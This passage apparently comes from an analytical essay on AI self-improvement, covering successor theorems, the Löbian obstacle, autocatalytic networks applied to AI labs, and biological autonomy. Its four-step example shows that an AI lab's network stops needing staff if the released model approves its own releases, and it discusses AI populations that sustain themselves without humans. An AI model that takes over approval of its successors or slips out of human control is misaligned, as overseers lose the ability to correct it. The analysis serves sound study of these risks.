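2. X knows Y's code, so X can write a program P that prints L. It only needs to paste Y's code into a general simulator and never has to run the result.
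3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that every program on L really is a notation. P prints nothing else, so X knows that P is a notation too.
4. The size of P is the smallest ordinal greater than the sizes of everything on L, which is Y's score.
5. X's score is greater than the size of every notation it knows, including P. So X scores higher than Y.

Although ordinals can increase forever, any decreasing sequence of them must end. A step down from ω, for example, always lands on a whole number, which leaves only finitely many further steps. So a line of AGIs must end if each one builds the next alone, knowing the next one's code and that it is truthful. Alexander compared this to the Knight-Darwin law, a nineteenth-century biological principle that no organism can fertilise itself forever without an occasional cross with another.

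The endless line of theorem-proving machines does not break this rule, because M₀ cannot prove that everything M₁ prints is true. If it could, it could conclude that T₀ is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Each machine in the line builds a successor that prints only true statements, but it cannot prove this, so the proof of the rule fails at its third step. The two measures also differ, since a machine can prove a new theorem about prime numbers without being able to name a larger ordinal.

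### Ways around the theorem

Alexander himself pointed out one way around the proof. Suppose X and a second AGI, X′, each write part of Y and keep their code secret from each other. Neither knows all of Y's code, so the proof doesn't apply to either, although both may trust Y if they trust each other. But if a single AGI built both X and X′, and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, then Y must score lower than that AGI. He speculated that people could restrict AGI reproduction by keeping the variety of AGIs small. This would be a fragile safeguard, because there are easier ways around the proof than keeping code secret.

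The theorem does not apply to trained models, mainly because nobody knows the successor to be truthful. A model with access to its successor's weights has the complete code, as the theorem requires. But no one knows how to prove that a language model will state only truths, and in practice these models make false statements, so neither parent nor child meets the theorem's conditions. The randomness in training would not be enough by itself to make the theorem inapplicable. Alexander extended the proof to a parent that knows its child will be one of several possible AGIs but not which one. If the parent knows that the child will be truthful, it must know that every candidate is truthful, and each candidate therefore scores lower than the parent.

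A child can also learn things after its parent has built it. The list in the proof contains what Y would output with no input from its environment. If Y runs an experiment, it may learn something that its parent could never have deduced from Y's code.

Finally, the score doesn't measure speed or skill. Alexander noted that Y may be faster than X and better at solving problems, even so much faster that X could never simulate it in practice. Y's discoveries follow from X's knowledge only in the way that the best move in every chess position follows from the rules, and working them out might take longer than the age of the universe. A successor that designs a weapon or breaks into a network in an afternoon is dangerous even if its parent could have done the same in a billion years.

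So the theorem does little to limit how capable successors can become. Its contrapositive is more useful. If a truthful successor scores at least as high as its parent, then either the parent doesn't know the successor's code or it doesn't know that the successor is truthful. Under these assumptions, a developer can have each generation of AI certify the next only if each successor knows less than its parent.

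### When a machine must prove that its successor is safe

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff reached a closely related limit in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal, and that wants to build a successor with the same standard. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will face situations that nobody has foreseen. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms T, the agent must prove from T, for every statement φ, that

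if T proves φ, then φ is true.

If a parent machine and its child both reason from the axioms of a theory T, the parent can guarantee the child's conclusions only by proving in T that if T proves a statement φ, then φ is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only for those statements φ that it can already prove. The case where φ is 0 = 1 shows why T can't prove it for every statement. T can prove that 0 is not 1, so if it could also prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1. This would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out unless T is inconsistent. A parent can get the guarantee for a child that reasons from weaker axioms, but that child can get it only for a still weaker grandchild.

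Alexander found the same limit in plain copying. A truthful AGI that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, but it can't know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would also know that it is truthful itself, and versions of Gödel's theorems rule this out for idealised machines that know their own code.

The Löbian obstacle stops an agent only if its designers forbid it to build anything without a proof. Myhill-style machines have no such rule, so they can keep improving, but nothing protects them from a mistake. If a fault made M₀ add the opposite axiom, that T₀ is inconsistent, M₁ would have a false axiom. No contradiction would ever reveal the error, because T₀ can't prove its own consistency and so can't refute the new axiom.

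The best-known design that does require proof is the Gödel machine. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes it as a computer that can inspect and modify all of its own behaviour. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, program and utility function, and part of the program searches for proofs. According to Ren and colleagues, it rewrites its code whenever it can prove that the change will raise expected utility. It can also rewrite the part that searches for proofs.

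A Gödel machine could safely adopt a faster sorting method if it proved that the method gives the same answers in less time. Switching to a proof searcher with stronger axioms would be harder because of the Löbian obstacle. The more practical difficulty is that most useful changes to an AI system have no proof of benefit. For example, no known axioms imply that a particular change to the training data will make the system better at chemistry.

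Zhang and colleagues reported that working systems therefore use statistical evidence instead of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the code around a language model and tests the results on external benchmarks. Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because it doesn't require the parent to prove anything about its successor. But it gives evidence only about situations similar to those tested, while Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a guarantee for situations nobody had foreseen.

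### Does a system have to simulate itself?

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different condition for lasting self-improvement. A system needs introspection, which they defined as the ability to simulate its own operations and any changes it might make. They built a program that obtains its own source code using the same technique as the self-printing program. It runs that code on a virtual machine, a computer simulated inside the program, so it can test a modified version before adopting it.

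The paper proves that, in this formal setting, programs of this kind exist and can carry out complete self-modification, which requires both an active program and a description of that program, as in von Neumann's machine. It also proves that these programs are equivalent to Gödel machines, in a sense the paper defines, and that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

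Improvement is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always tell whether a change would make a system better. Suppose a change makes a system run some program q first and then do its job slightly better than before. If q eventually stops, the change is an improvement, ignoring the delay. If q runs forever, the system never gets to its job. A procedure that could tell whether any given change is an improvement could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Self-simulation doesn't help, because simulating a program that never stops also takes forever. In practice, a system has to limit itself to changes whose effects it can prove or test.

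Zhang and colleagues' claims about language models are conjectures. They hypothesised that something like von Neumann's threshold governs the models' self-improvement, and called introspection a "candidate necessary condition". Their view that current models fall short of the threshold is a judgement about how the models are built, and they stated that it doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

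They supported the conjecture with evidence that self-improvement tends to stall. In a 2023 experiment called Self-Refine, models that criticised and revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds. A 2024 study found that models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning, and sometimes made it worse. But these experiments asked a fixed model to revise its answers, which is very different from training a successor. The results are also evidence of a lack of reliable feedback at least as much as of a lack of self-knowledge. A programming agent that runs its code against tests gets such feedback without having any model of itself. Model collapse doesn't support the conjecture either, since they say it would affect even a system with a perfect self-model.

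A complete self-model is also not enough for improvement. In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case imagined a robot with a transparent front that reads its whole program in a mirror and copies it onto a board. What the robot does with this description depends on how its designers built it, and it can't determine from the description alone which changes would help.

### Improvement without a self-model

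Evolution is the clearest evidence that improvement across generations does not require introspection. A bacterium follows its genome and copies it, but doesn't simulate what a mutation would do. Most mutations are useless or harmful, but the few helpful ones spread because their carriers leave more offspring.

The same happens in software. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter from a history of self-reproducing machines, describes how occasional copying errors in Tierra led to programs that copied themselves faster. Some programs became parasites, which could no longer reproduce alone and used their neighbours' code instead. No program predicted that any of these changes would help it reproduce.

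A defender of the introspection threshold could reply that evolution is not self-improvement, because the environment decides which changes to a population survive. Zhang and colleagues were concerned with a system that improves itself autonomously. That is a fair reply, but it makes the threshold much less important for AI development. A laboratory could generate many variants of its training code, train a model with each and keep the best. Successors would improve even if no model in the line could simulate itself. A good self-model would mainly save money by ruling out bad variants before anyone paid for the training runs.

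Evolution doesn't guarantee progress. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* points out that machines that can pass on mutations need not become more complex, and may not evolve at all. Von Neumann's own design contained no source of variation. *More Recent Developments* reported that every artificial evolutionary system up to that time had levelled off after an initial burst of novelty. A lack of self-models doesn't explain this, because bacteria and plants lack them too, and life has kept producing new forms for billions of years. One possible explanation is that natural environments are far richer than simulated ones.

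AI development falls between blind mutation and complete introspection. In 1991, J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin discussed how artificial organisms might speed up their own evolution by deliberately rewriting their genetic material. A model that edits the training code for its successor does something similar. It can use what it knows about machine learning to propose changes much better than random ones, without proving that they will work or understanding its own weights. But the good proposals still have to be separated from the bad. In Tierra, competition for memory and processor time did this automatically. An AI laboratory has to choose its own tests, and a flawed test will favour successors that are better only at passing it.

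## When can a network of tools keep itself going?

An AI company uses several programs to build a new model. One cleans the text that the model will learn from, another writes code, and a third runs the training, while people decide whether to release the result. Each program may be only a tool, and none can build a copy of itself. But Gitik's two robots, which could each hold one end of a frame, reproduced as a pair although neither could reproduce alone. A larger collection of tools might do the same. A theory of such collections already exists, because chemists faced a similar puzzle about how life began.

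### Molecules that make each other

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. Some reactions in living things take minutes with a catalyst but would take thousands of years without one. In one well-known account, life began with an RNA molecule that catalysed its own formation. Stuart Kauffman argued in 1971 that life could have begun without such a molecule. Orbiter's *How Did Life Begin? (Part 3)* quotes his claim that "no molecule need catalyze its own formation". A set of molecules can reproduce if its members catalyse each other's formation.

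*Weaving, Bending, Patching, Mending the Fabric of Reality* (Gabora, 2013) gives the smallest case. Molecule A catalyses the conversion of X into B, and molecule B catalyses the conversion of Y into A. Neither molecule copies itself, but together they make more of both as long as X and Y keep arriving. Kauffman called such a group an autocatalytic set.

Unlike von Neumann's machine, the pair has no tape. The chemist Manfred Eigen considered almost the same idea in 1971 and rejected it because he thought a set without a tape could form but never evolve into anything more complex. Later simulations showed that autocatalytic sets can evolve, at least to some extent. Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2012) explained in *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* that a large set often contains smaller ones, which can join it or split off. Gaining or losing a smaller set acts as a mutation.

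Autocatalytic sets also exist outside simulations. Chemists built the first one in 1994, and later ones contained up to 16 RNA molecules or nine short proteins. Chemists carefully designed these sets in the laboratory, but biologists have since found others in the metabolism of living cells. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) reports that researchers found them in all 6,700 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms they examined, and that these sets contained no DNA, RNA or proteins.

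### The definition and the pruning algorithm

Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, sets out the definition that he and the mathematician Mike Steel published in 2004. A network consists of:

- X, the types of molecule
- R, the reactions, each of which turns a set of reactants A into a set of products B
- C, a list of pairs (x, r), each meaning that molecule x catalyses reaction r
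- F, the food set, which contains the molecules that the environment supplies

For any group of reactions R′, cl(R′) is the set of everything that R′ can make from the food set, together with the food itself. To find it, we start with the food set, add the products of every reaction in R′ whose reactants are already present, and repeat until nothing new appears. We ignore catalysts in this calculation.

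R′ is a reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated set, or RAF set, if it contains at least one reaction and every reaction in it meets two conditions:

1. All its reactants are in cl(R′).
2. At least one of its catalysts is in cl(R′).

The conditions are stricter for reactants than for catalysts. If two molecules are each an ingredient of the other, neither can ever form from food, because each would have to exist before the other. Two molecules that catalyse each other can form, because a reaction can still happen slowly without its catalyst. Once one of them has formed by chance, both reactions run quickly.

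To find a RAF set, a computer starts with all the reactions and discards those that cannot belong to one. In the notation of *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (2012), R₀ is the full set of reactions, and

Rᵢ₊₁ = the reactions in Rᵢ that have all their reactants and at least one catalyst in cl(Rᵢ).

The computer repeats this until a round removes nothing. Any reactions that remain form the largest RAF set in the network, which contains all the others. If none remain, the network has no RAF set.

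The algorithm never removes a reaction that belongs to a RAF set. If the remaining reactions include a RAF set S, they can make everything that S can make, so every reaction in S still has its reactants and a catalyst. Each round of pruning therefore keeps all of S. The algorithm is also fast enough for large networks, since its running time grows only polynomially with the network's size.

This argument does not depend on chemistry. *Autocatalytic Sets Extended* (2012) restates the algorithm for any finite collection of elements that each have some requirement. The algorithm works as long as adding elements never reduces what the collection provides. The steps a company takes to build an AI model can satisfy this condition, at least in simplified form.

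### A four-step example

The following network is an invented example, far simpler than any company's real process.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text, computing | data | released model |
| 2 | text | code | released model |
| 3 | data, code, computing | candidate model | code |
| 4 | candidate model | released model | staff |

An existing model prepares training data from raw text and turns written specifications into training code. The code runs the training, so it is both an input and the catalyst of step 3. Staff then examine the candidate and approve its release. The food set consists of text, computing and staff.

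Pruning removes none of the four steps. Text and computing yield data and code, these yield a candidate, and the candidate yields a released model, so every input and catalyst is available. The network is therefore a RAF set, even though no step makes a copy of its own catalyst.

The network could not have started at full speed, because steps 1 and 2 need a released model to run that fast and only step 4 makes one. At first, people had to prepare the data and write the code without a model's help, much as a chemical set starts with a slow, uncatalysed reaction.

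Now remove staff from the food set. The network collapses in three rounds:

1. Step 4 has no catalyst, so the algorithm removes it.
2. Nothing now makes a released model, so steps 1 and 2 lose their catalyst and go too.
3. Nothing now makes data or code, so step 3 goes as well.

If the company instead lets the released model approve candidates, the model catalyses step 4, and all four steps survive with only text and computing in the food set. If we next remove computing, all four steps fail in a single round. Steps 1 and 3 lack an input, step 4 has no candidate to work on, and step 2 has no released model to catalyse it.

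| Food set | Catalyst of step 4 | Surviving steps |
|---|---|---|
| text, computing, staff | staff | all four |
| text, computing | staff | none |
| text, computing | released model | all four |
| text | released model | none |

The second and third cases differ only in who approves the release. The company could make that change in an afternoon, without a more capable model, and the network would then no longer need its staff.

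We can ask which human inputs a company could withdraw before the network collapsed, rather than whether the system reproduces itself. This is a better question because it has a definite answer for any network that someone has written down. An analyst has to test combinations of inputs, because withdrawing them one at a time can mislead. For example, if either staff or outside contractors could approve a release, the network would survive the loss of either group but not of both. Hordijk and colleagues gave a fast method for the related problem of finding the steps that every smaller RAF set inside a larger one must contain. In the four-step example, all four steps are required, because the others fail if any one is lost.

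### How easily do such networks arise?

Kauffman studied this question in 1986 with a model in which molecules are strings built from two letters, such as *abba*. Reactions join two strings or cut one in two, and each molecule has the same small chance of catalysing any given reaction. A string of n letters can form in n − 1 ways, because the join can fall between any two neighbouring letters. As the strings get longer, the number of reactions per molecule therefore grows, and each molecule is more likely to catalyse at least one.

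RAF sets need surprisingly little catalysis. *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* (Smith, Steel and Hordijk, 2013) cites simulations in which half the random networks of strings up to 10 letters long contained a RAF set when each molecule catalysed 1.29 reactions on average. For strings of up to 20 letters, the figure was 1.48.

Hordijk and Kauffman (2022), in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, replaced the molecules with goods. New goods come from combining up to four existing ones, as a cart combines wheels and a box. If there are M types of good, the expected number of new ones in the next time step is

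αM + α²·C(M, 2) + α³·C(M, 3) + α⁴·C(M, 4),

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of M, and α = 0.01. With 10 goods, this comes to about 0.1 new goods per step. With 400 goods it is about 33, and with 1,000 it is about 640. The model therefore produces a long period of slow growth and then an explosion, which resembles the history of economic growth.

Goods can also act as catalysts, as when a hammer helps to make a table without becoming part of it. In the model, every good had the same probability p of helping to produce any other. Each simulation began with 10 goods, which served as the food set, and ended when there were at least 1,000. Hordijk and Kauffman ran 1,000 simulations for each of 16 values of p and applied the pruning algorithm to the final networks. They found no RAF sets when p was below 0.0030, RAF sets in about half the runs at p = 0.0044, and RAF sets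 almost always when p was above 0.0060.

At the halfway point, each good helped to produce 5.5 others on average, several times the level that Kauffman's molecules need. Goods need more because each has only one recipe, while a molecule can usually form in several ways. With an average of 5.5 catalysts per recipe, the chance that a recipe has none is about e⁻⁵·⁵, or 0.4%. The final networks had about 1,250 goods, so about five recipes would lack a catalyst. Each of these also rules out every later good that depends on it.

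The RAF sets also tended to appear suddenly. In one run with p = 0.01, the first sizeable set contained 337 of the 405 existing goods. Six steps later there were 1,144 goods, and the set included almost all of them. When Hordijk and Kauffman deleted recipes from this set one at a time, most deletions made little difference, but a few destroyed nearly the whole set.

They concluded that their results strongly support the view of the economy as an autocatalytic set. That goes too far, because the computer assigned the catalysts at random. The simulations show that such sets are likely if goods help to produce each other often enough, but they don't measure how often real goods do so. The model also leaves out workers. A hammer helps to make a table only if someone swings it, and the model assumes someone will. It therefore can't show whether an economy, or an AI industry, would keep going if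 people withdrew.

The assumption that all goods are equally helpful is also unrealistic, since a computer is useful in far more kinds of production than a hammer. Kim and Sönmez (2026), in *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?*, dropped this assumption for molecules. They gave each molecule a random weight for its general activity as a catalyst, and each pairing of molecule and reaction a compatibility. The probability that a reaction r has no catalyst is then

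e^(−λM(r)),

where λ sets the overall level of catalysis and M(r) is the sum of all the molecules' weights, each multiplied by that molecule's compatibility with r. A single enormous weight can make M(r) large for every reaction at once. Kim and Sönmez proved that if the weights vary so widely that they have no finite average, RAF sets can become almost certain in large networks even as λ shrinks towards zero. One very active molecule can be enough.

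A general-purpose language model resembles such a molecule, because the same model can clean data, write code and check results. In the four-step example, the released model catalyses three of the steps. The proof concerns very large random networks, so it gives no probability for any actual company. But it removes one reason to expect self-sustaining networks to be rare, which is that they would need many different specialised tools. A network that depends on one catalyst is also fragile, because it stops if that catalyst is withdrawn.

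### How much of itself can a factory make?

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group tried to work out in detail what a self-sustaining network of machines would need. It designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and build copies of itself from lunar soil. The group's report, published in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), addresses where the parts would come from, a problem von Neumann had set aside by letting his machine find its parts floating in a lake.

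NASA's group called this problem closure. A factory can fully replicate itself only if it can make every one of its smallest components. It must also supply its own energy and control its own operations, which the group called energy closure and information closure. A factory directed by people on Earth has only partial information closure. Even a completely closed factory still takes in sunlight and soil from outside.

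Because each machine needs other machines to make it, the list of parts may never end. The list is finite if the average part requires less than one new kind of part, and infinite otherwise. For example, suppose a factory starts with 100 kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of half a new kind. The total is 100 + 50 + 25 + …, or 200. If each kind requires an average of 0.9 of a new kind, the total is 1,000.

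Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that a factory could make 90–96% of what it needed. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", by analogy with nutrients that the body needs in small amounts but can't make. They included microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to manufacture. The corresponding measure is the Tukey Ratio:

Tukey Ratio = mass of supplies from outside ÷ mass of all inputs needed for replication.

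A factory that imports 5 tons out of every 100 has a Tukey Ratio of 5%, and a fully self-replicating factory has a ratio of zero.

The last few per cent of closure require by far the most soil. To obtain a chemical element, the factory must process an amount of soil, per kilogram of factory, equal to the element's share of the factory divided by the product of its share of the soil and the efficiency of extraction. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron and about 0.0014% copper, and NASA's group assumed an efficiency of 93%. For an invented factory that is half iron and 0.1% copper, the iron takes about 4 kilograms of soil and the copper about 75. For its own designs, the group found that processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory gave more than 90% closure. Complete closure took 45 kilograms for a design that used 18 elements and 2,984 for one that used 84. The group concluded that it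 might be cheaper to import the last 5–10% from Earth.

The percentage is useful for estimating costs, but it is a poor measure of independence. A factory that makes 95% of its own mass can't build a working copy if it has no microchips. The pruning algorithm would treat the missing chips as it treated the missing staff in the four-step example, where people catalysed only one step but the whole network failed without them.

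The same caution applies to figures about AI companies. Claude writes a large share of Anthropic's new code, but we can't infer from that whether the company could do without the people who do the rest of the work. Their contribution might be easy to replace, or it might be the vitamin part. To tell which, we would need to know what each of them does and whether anything else in the network could do it.

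### What the answer depends on

The most important choice is what to put in the food set. In the four-step example, "computing" covers chip factories, power stations, mines and all the people who work in them. With computing in the food set, the network no longer needs staff once the model approves releases. If the analyst adds steps that make chips and generate power, and engineers catalyse those steps, the network needs people again. Neither analysis is wrong, but the first takes computing as given and the second includes its production. Xie's rule for self-reproducing software, which requires a declared list of everything the host provides, would help here too, because a claim that an AI network is self-sustaining means little unless the food set is stated.

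In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed as a milestone a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She thought it plausible within 5 to 10 years. This milestone corresponds to the strictest choice of food set, which contains only raw materials and natural sources of energy. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she explained that the systems would have to repair their equipment, run the power plants, mine quartz, and turn it into silicon and then chips. A company could automate all its research long before reaching this milestone and still depend on the rest of the economy.

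Catalysis is also only an analogy for research work. A chemical catalyst speeds up something that would happen anyway. This is true of a model that writes code, because programmers could write the code more slowly themselves, but not of a manager who approves a release, because the approval isn't meant to speed anything up. The definition also requires only one catalyst per step, so if a step needs both an engineer and a model, listing both as catalysts would make the engineer look dispensable. Listing the engineer as an input avoids this problem and can reverse the result.

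People can also stop a step, which the definition doesn't account for. Chemists call a substance that blocks a reaction an inhibitor. Smith and colleagues noted that a single inhibitor can prevent a reaction no matter how many catalysts the reaction has. A regulator who can ban a training run is an inhibitor in this sense. A network may therefore not need people and still be under their control, as long as someone can block a step or cut off the computing. Inhibitors also break the condition that makes pruning reliable, because adding a step may now block other steps. Determining whether a network contains a RAF set that no inhibitor blocks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large networks.

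Rates cause a similar difficulty. NASA's group asked separately whether a factory can make all its parts, whether it can make enough of them, and whether it can make them fast enough. Pruning checks only the first. A network that makes chips more slowly than they wear out passes the test but eventually stops working. Closure of constraints, an idea from biology, does account for wear. Smith and colleagues defined a stricter kind of RAF set in which every molecule forms at least as fast as it disappears. Searching for one is again NP-complete, although checking a particular set is easy.

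Some RAF sets can grow as well as keep going. In *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis*, Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026) proved that if a RAF set needs at least one uncatalysed reaction to get started, it contains a loop that can make more of each of its members than it uses. The four-step network is a set of this kind. Suppose that each run of a step uses up one unit of each input that isn't its catalyst, and that code counts as used up in training. One released model could help to run steps 1 and 2 three times each, making three units of data and three of code. Running step 3 twice uses two of each and makes two candidates. Running step 4 once turns one candidate into a second released model, leaving one unit of data, one of code and one candidate.

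This result is weaker for software than for molecules, because a company can already copy a model's file at almost no cost. The surplus is more models, not better ones. The theorem also doesn't show that the steps will run in suitable proportions, only that they can. Whether AI research amplifies itself, within one laboratory or across several, depends on actual rates of improvement.

A network can also meet the definition while its quality declines. Suppose we add a fifth step to the example, in which a released model uses computing to write new text. If the model also approves releases, the network needs only computing to keep going. But the models would then learn only from text written by earlier models, which is how model collapse occurs. All five steps would pass the pruning test in every generation while the models got steadily worse.

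A RAF set needs no goals. The compiler that translates its own source code forms a RAF set with a single step, which takes source code and computing as inputs and has the compiler as both catalyst and product. The source code belongs to the food set because programmers write it. The compiler's first version, which programmers wrote in an older language, corresponds to the uncatalysed reaction. The pruning algorithm keeps this loop just as it keeps a network of AI agents that pursue their own goals, provided that each step has its inputs and a catalyst.

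## When is a system autonomous in the biological sense?

A self-translating compiler and a living cell both pass the pruning test, but many biologists and philosophers would say the test leaves out what makes an organism an agent. In their tradition, an agent is a system that acts to keep itself in existence. A bacterium dies if it stops finding food, whereas a compiler lasts just as long whether it translates programs well or badly.

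Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, two Chilean biologists, gave this idea its modern form in the early 1970s with the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, metabolism makes the molecules of the outer membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals that metabolism needs from drifting away. Self-production here means that a system constantly rebuilds itself, not that it has offspring. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, 1974) presents a computer simulation of a minimal autopoietic system. The opposite term in the *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* is allopoiesis, for systems that produce something other than their own maintenance. A car factory is allopoietic because it makes cars.

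Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, objected that autopoiesis doesn't specify what has to form the loop. Many natural processes form loops, including the water cycle, which nobody thinks is alive. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had suggested separating the material that a process transforms from whatever does the transforming. He argued that an organism must make everything inside it that does the transforming. Montévil and Mossio agreed, but found his account too abstract to apply to a real organism. They combined it with an idea of Stuart Kauffman's about engines. An engine's cylinder directs the expansion of hot gas so that it does useful work. The engine doesn't make its own cylinder, whereas an organism uses part of its work to build the structures that direct its energy.

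### What is a constraint?

Montévil and Mossio called these structures constraints. Suppose that some process turns A into B. A structure C is a constraint on the process, at a time scale τ, if it meets two conditions:

1. The process goes differently with C than without it.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same at the time scale τ.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. They carry oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would spread only by diffusion. Their layout doesn't change in the 20 seconds or so that blood takes to go round the body, though it does change over months as the body grows new vessels. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction, changes briefly when it binds to a molecule and returns to its original form when the reaction is over. It is therefore a constraint at the time scale of the whole reaction, but not over a much shorter period,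 when it is partway through binding, or a much longer one, when it decays.

The heart looks like a counterexample because it seems to give its own energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio replied that the usual description conflates a process with a constraint. In the process, each beat converts chemical energy stored in the heart muscle into the motion of the blood. The constraint is the architecture that directs this conversion: the arrangement of the muscle fibres, the shape of the chambers and the tissue that conducts electrical signals. This architecture is almost the same after a beat as before it. In any system, we need to distinguish what the system uses up from what directs that use.

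### How do constraints form a closed set?

Constraints wear out. One constraint depends on another if the other directs a process that makes, repairs or replaces it. An enzyme, for example, depends on the ribosomes that assemble new copies of it and on the RNA that they read. El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, state the formal condition. A set of constraints realises closure if, for every constraint Cᵢ in the set,

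1. Cᵢ depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set, and
2. at least one other constraint in the set depends directly on Cᵢ.

In a patient with a pacemaker and a kidney stone, the heart, blood vessels and kidneys each depend on another of the three and support another. The heart pumps the blood that nourishes the vessels and kidneys, the vessels carry oxygen to the heart muscle, and the kidneys keep the blood's composition within the limits that the other organs need. The pacemaker supports the heart but fails the first condition, because nothing in the body makes or repairs it. The kidney stone is formed by the kidney but fails the second condition, because it maintains nothing.

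We can find the closed part of any such network by using the pruning algorithm to discard constraints that fail either condition. Here the first round removes the pacemaker and the stone, leaving the three organs. The organs form a closed set although the patient needs food, air and even a pacemaker from outside, because closure concerns the constraints and not the matter and energy that flow past them. An autocatalytic set has a similar loop, but its catalysts may all come from the food set, whereas a closed set of constraints has to maintain its own constraints.

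The water cycle is not autonomous in this sense because it is a loop of processes. Seawater becomes vapour and vapour becomes rain, so each stage is used up in producing the next. The slopes that direct the rivers are constraints, but the rain doesn't build them in a way that depends on the rivers continuing to flow downhill.

### Why would survival give a system goals?

Organisms are also precarious. Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson define a system as precarious if each of its processes would stop or run down without the support of the others (quoted in Tomczyk, 2024, *I Act Therefore I Live?*). A cell's proteins break down and its salts leak through the membrane, so unlike a rock, it has to keep working to stay as it is.

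Biologists in this tradition use precariousness to explain how purposes can exist without a designer. A heart that stops pumping destroys the organism that maintains it, so whether the heart is working properly does not depend on anyone having designed it or watching it. A hammer, by contrast, has a purpose only because people want to drive nails. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argued on these grounds that a closed set of constraints has a purpose of its own, which is to maintain itself.

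This argument establishes a standard of success, but it doesn't show that the system pursues it. A candle flame goes out if it stops melting wax, yet it does nothing new when the wax runs low. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, which requires an agent to notice, in some minimal sense, that conditions are getting worse and change its behaviour to improve them. A bacterium does this when it swims towards a higher concentration of glucose.

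In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde combined these ideas into a definition of agency with three conditions, which Tomczyk sets out:

- Individuality: the system's own activity makes it a distinct thing, without an observer having to draw the boundary.
- Asymmetry: the system is a source of its interactions with the environment and doesn't merely undergo them.
- Normativity: the system regulates these interactions by norms that come from its own conditions of survival.

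A newborn kitten isn't the agent of its movement when its mother drags it closer for warmth, because the movement fails the asymmetry condition. A Parkinson's tremor starts inside the person's body but fails the normativity condition because it serves no goal of theirs. The swimming bacterium meets all three conditions.

These conditions are stricter than the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, because they also require a system's goals to be its own. A coding agent that changes its approach when a software test fails can satisfy the causal test, but it doesn't meet the biological conditions if it fixes software only because people trained and instructed it to.

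The biological definition also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The cognitive scientist Fred Cummins pointed out that if we treat the mother cat and her kittens as one system, the kitten's movement comes from within that system. Similarly, the thermostat became an agent only when we included its designers in the system.

### What maintains a language model?

To apply the definition to a language model, we can list the structures it needs and ask what maintains each.

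| Structure | What it directs | What makes or repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the conversion of a prompt into a reply | training runs, and storage systems that keep copies |
| Code | the running and training of the model | programmers, increasingly with AI agents |
| Chips | electric current, so that it performs calculations | chip factories and technicians |
| Power equipment | the flow of electricity to the chips | power companies and their suppliers |

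All four are constraints. The weights, for example, shape every reply and are unchanged afterwards. The chips turn the electricity itself into heat, so it is not a constraint. It corresponds to the chemical energy in heart muscle.

In the first case, the model only chats with users, and its replies don't repair chips, improve the code or preserve the weights. Like the kidney stone, the weights depend on the structures that produced them, here the code and chips, but no other structure on the list depends on the weights. The chips and power equipment depend on factories and companies outside the list, so pruning leaves nothing on it.

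In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reached a similar conclusion by applying the three conditions of agency to language models. They found that a language model fails individuality because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. It fails normativity because it doesn't generate its own goals. It partly fails asymmetry because it takes part in a conversation without being its origin and lasting source.

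Barandiaran and Almendros called the language model an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". It has no purposes of its own, but it can carry out tasks that have a purpose, because the texts it learned from and the people it talks to supply one. They warned that dismissing the model as just a statistical trick leads people to underestimate how much the technology can do, for good or ill. They also argued that it changes its users' agency in a new way. A hammer helps a carpenter carry out an existing intention, but when a writer starts a sentence and accepts the model's ending, part of the intention forms in the exchange. They named this "midtended" agency. This intermediate account fits a chatbot well. It fits less well an agent that works for hours without a user's input, because the user then contributes little beyond the original request.

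AI agents have memory, use tools and respond to the results. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) concluded that this feedback loop doesn't amount to closure, because it circulates information without rebuilding the structures that make it possible. For example, an agent that books a flight, reads the confirmation and updates its notes doesn't change its weights or chips, though an agent whose job is to write training code might.

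### What if the model writes its own training code?

The weights have a different role when a model writes training code. They direct the conversion of an engineer's specification into code, and they stay the same during the hours this takes. The code then directs the conversion of data into new weights, and it stays the same during the weeks of training. Because the weights and the code also depend on each other, the pair meets both of El-Hani and colleagues' conditions.

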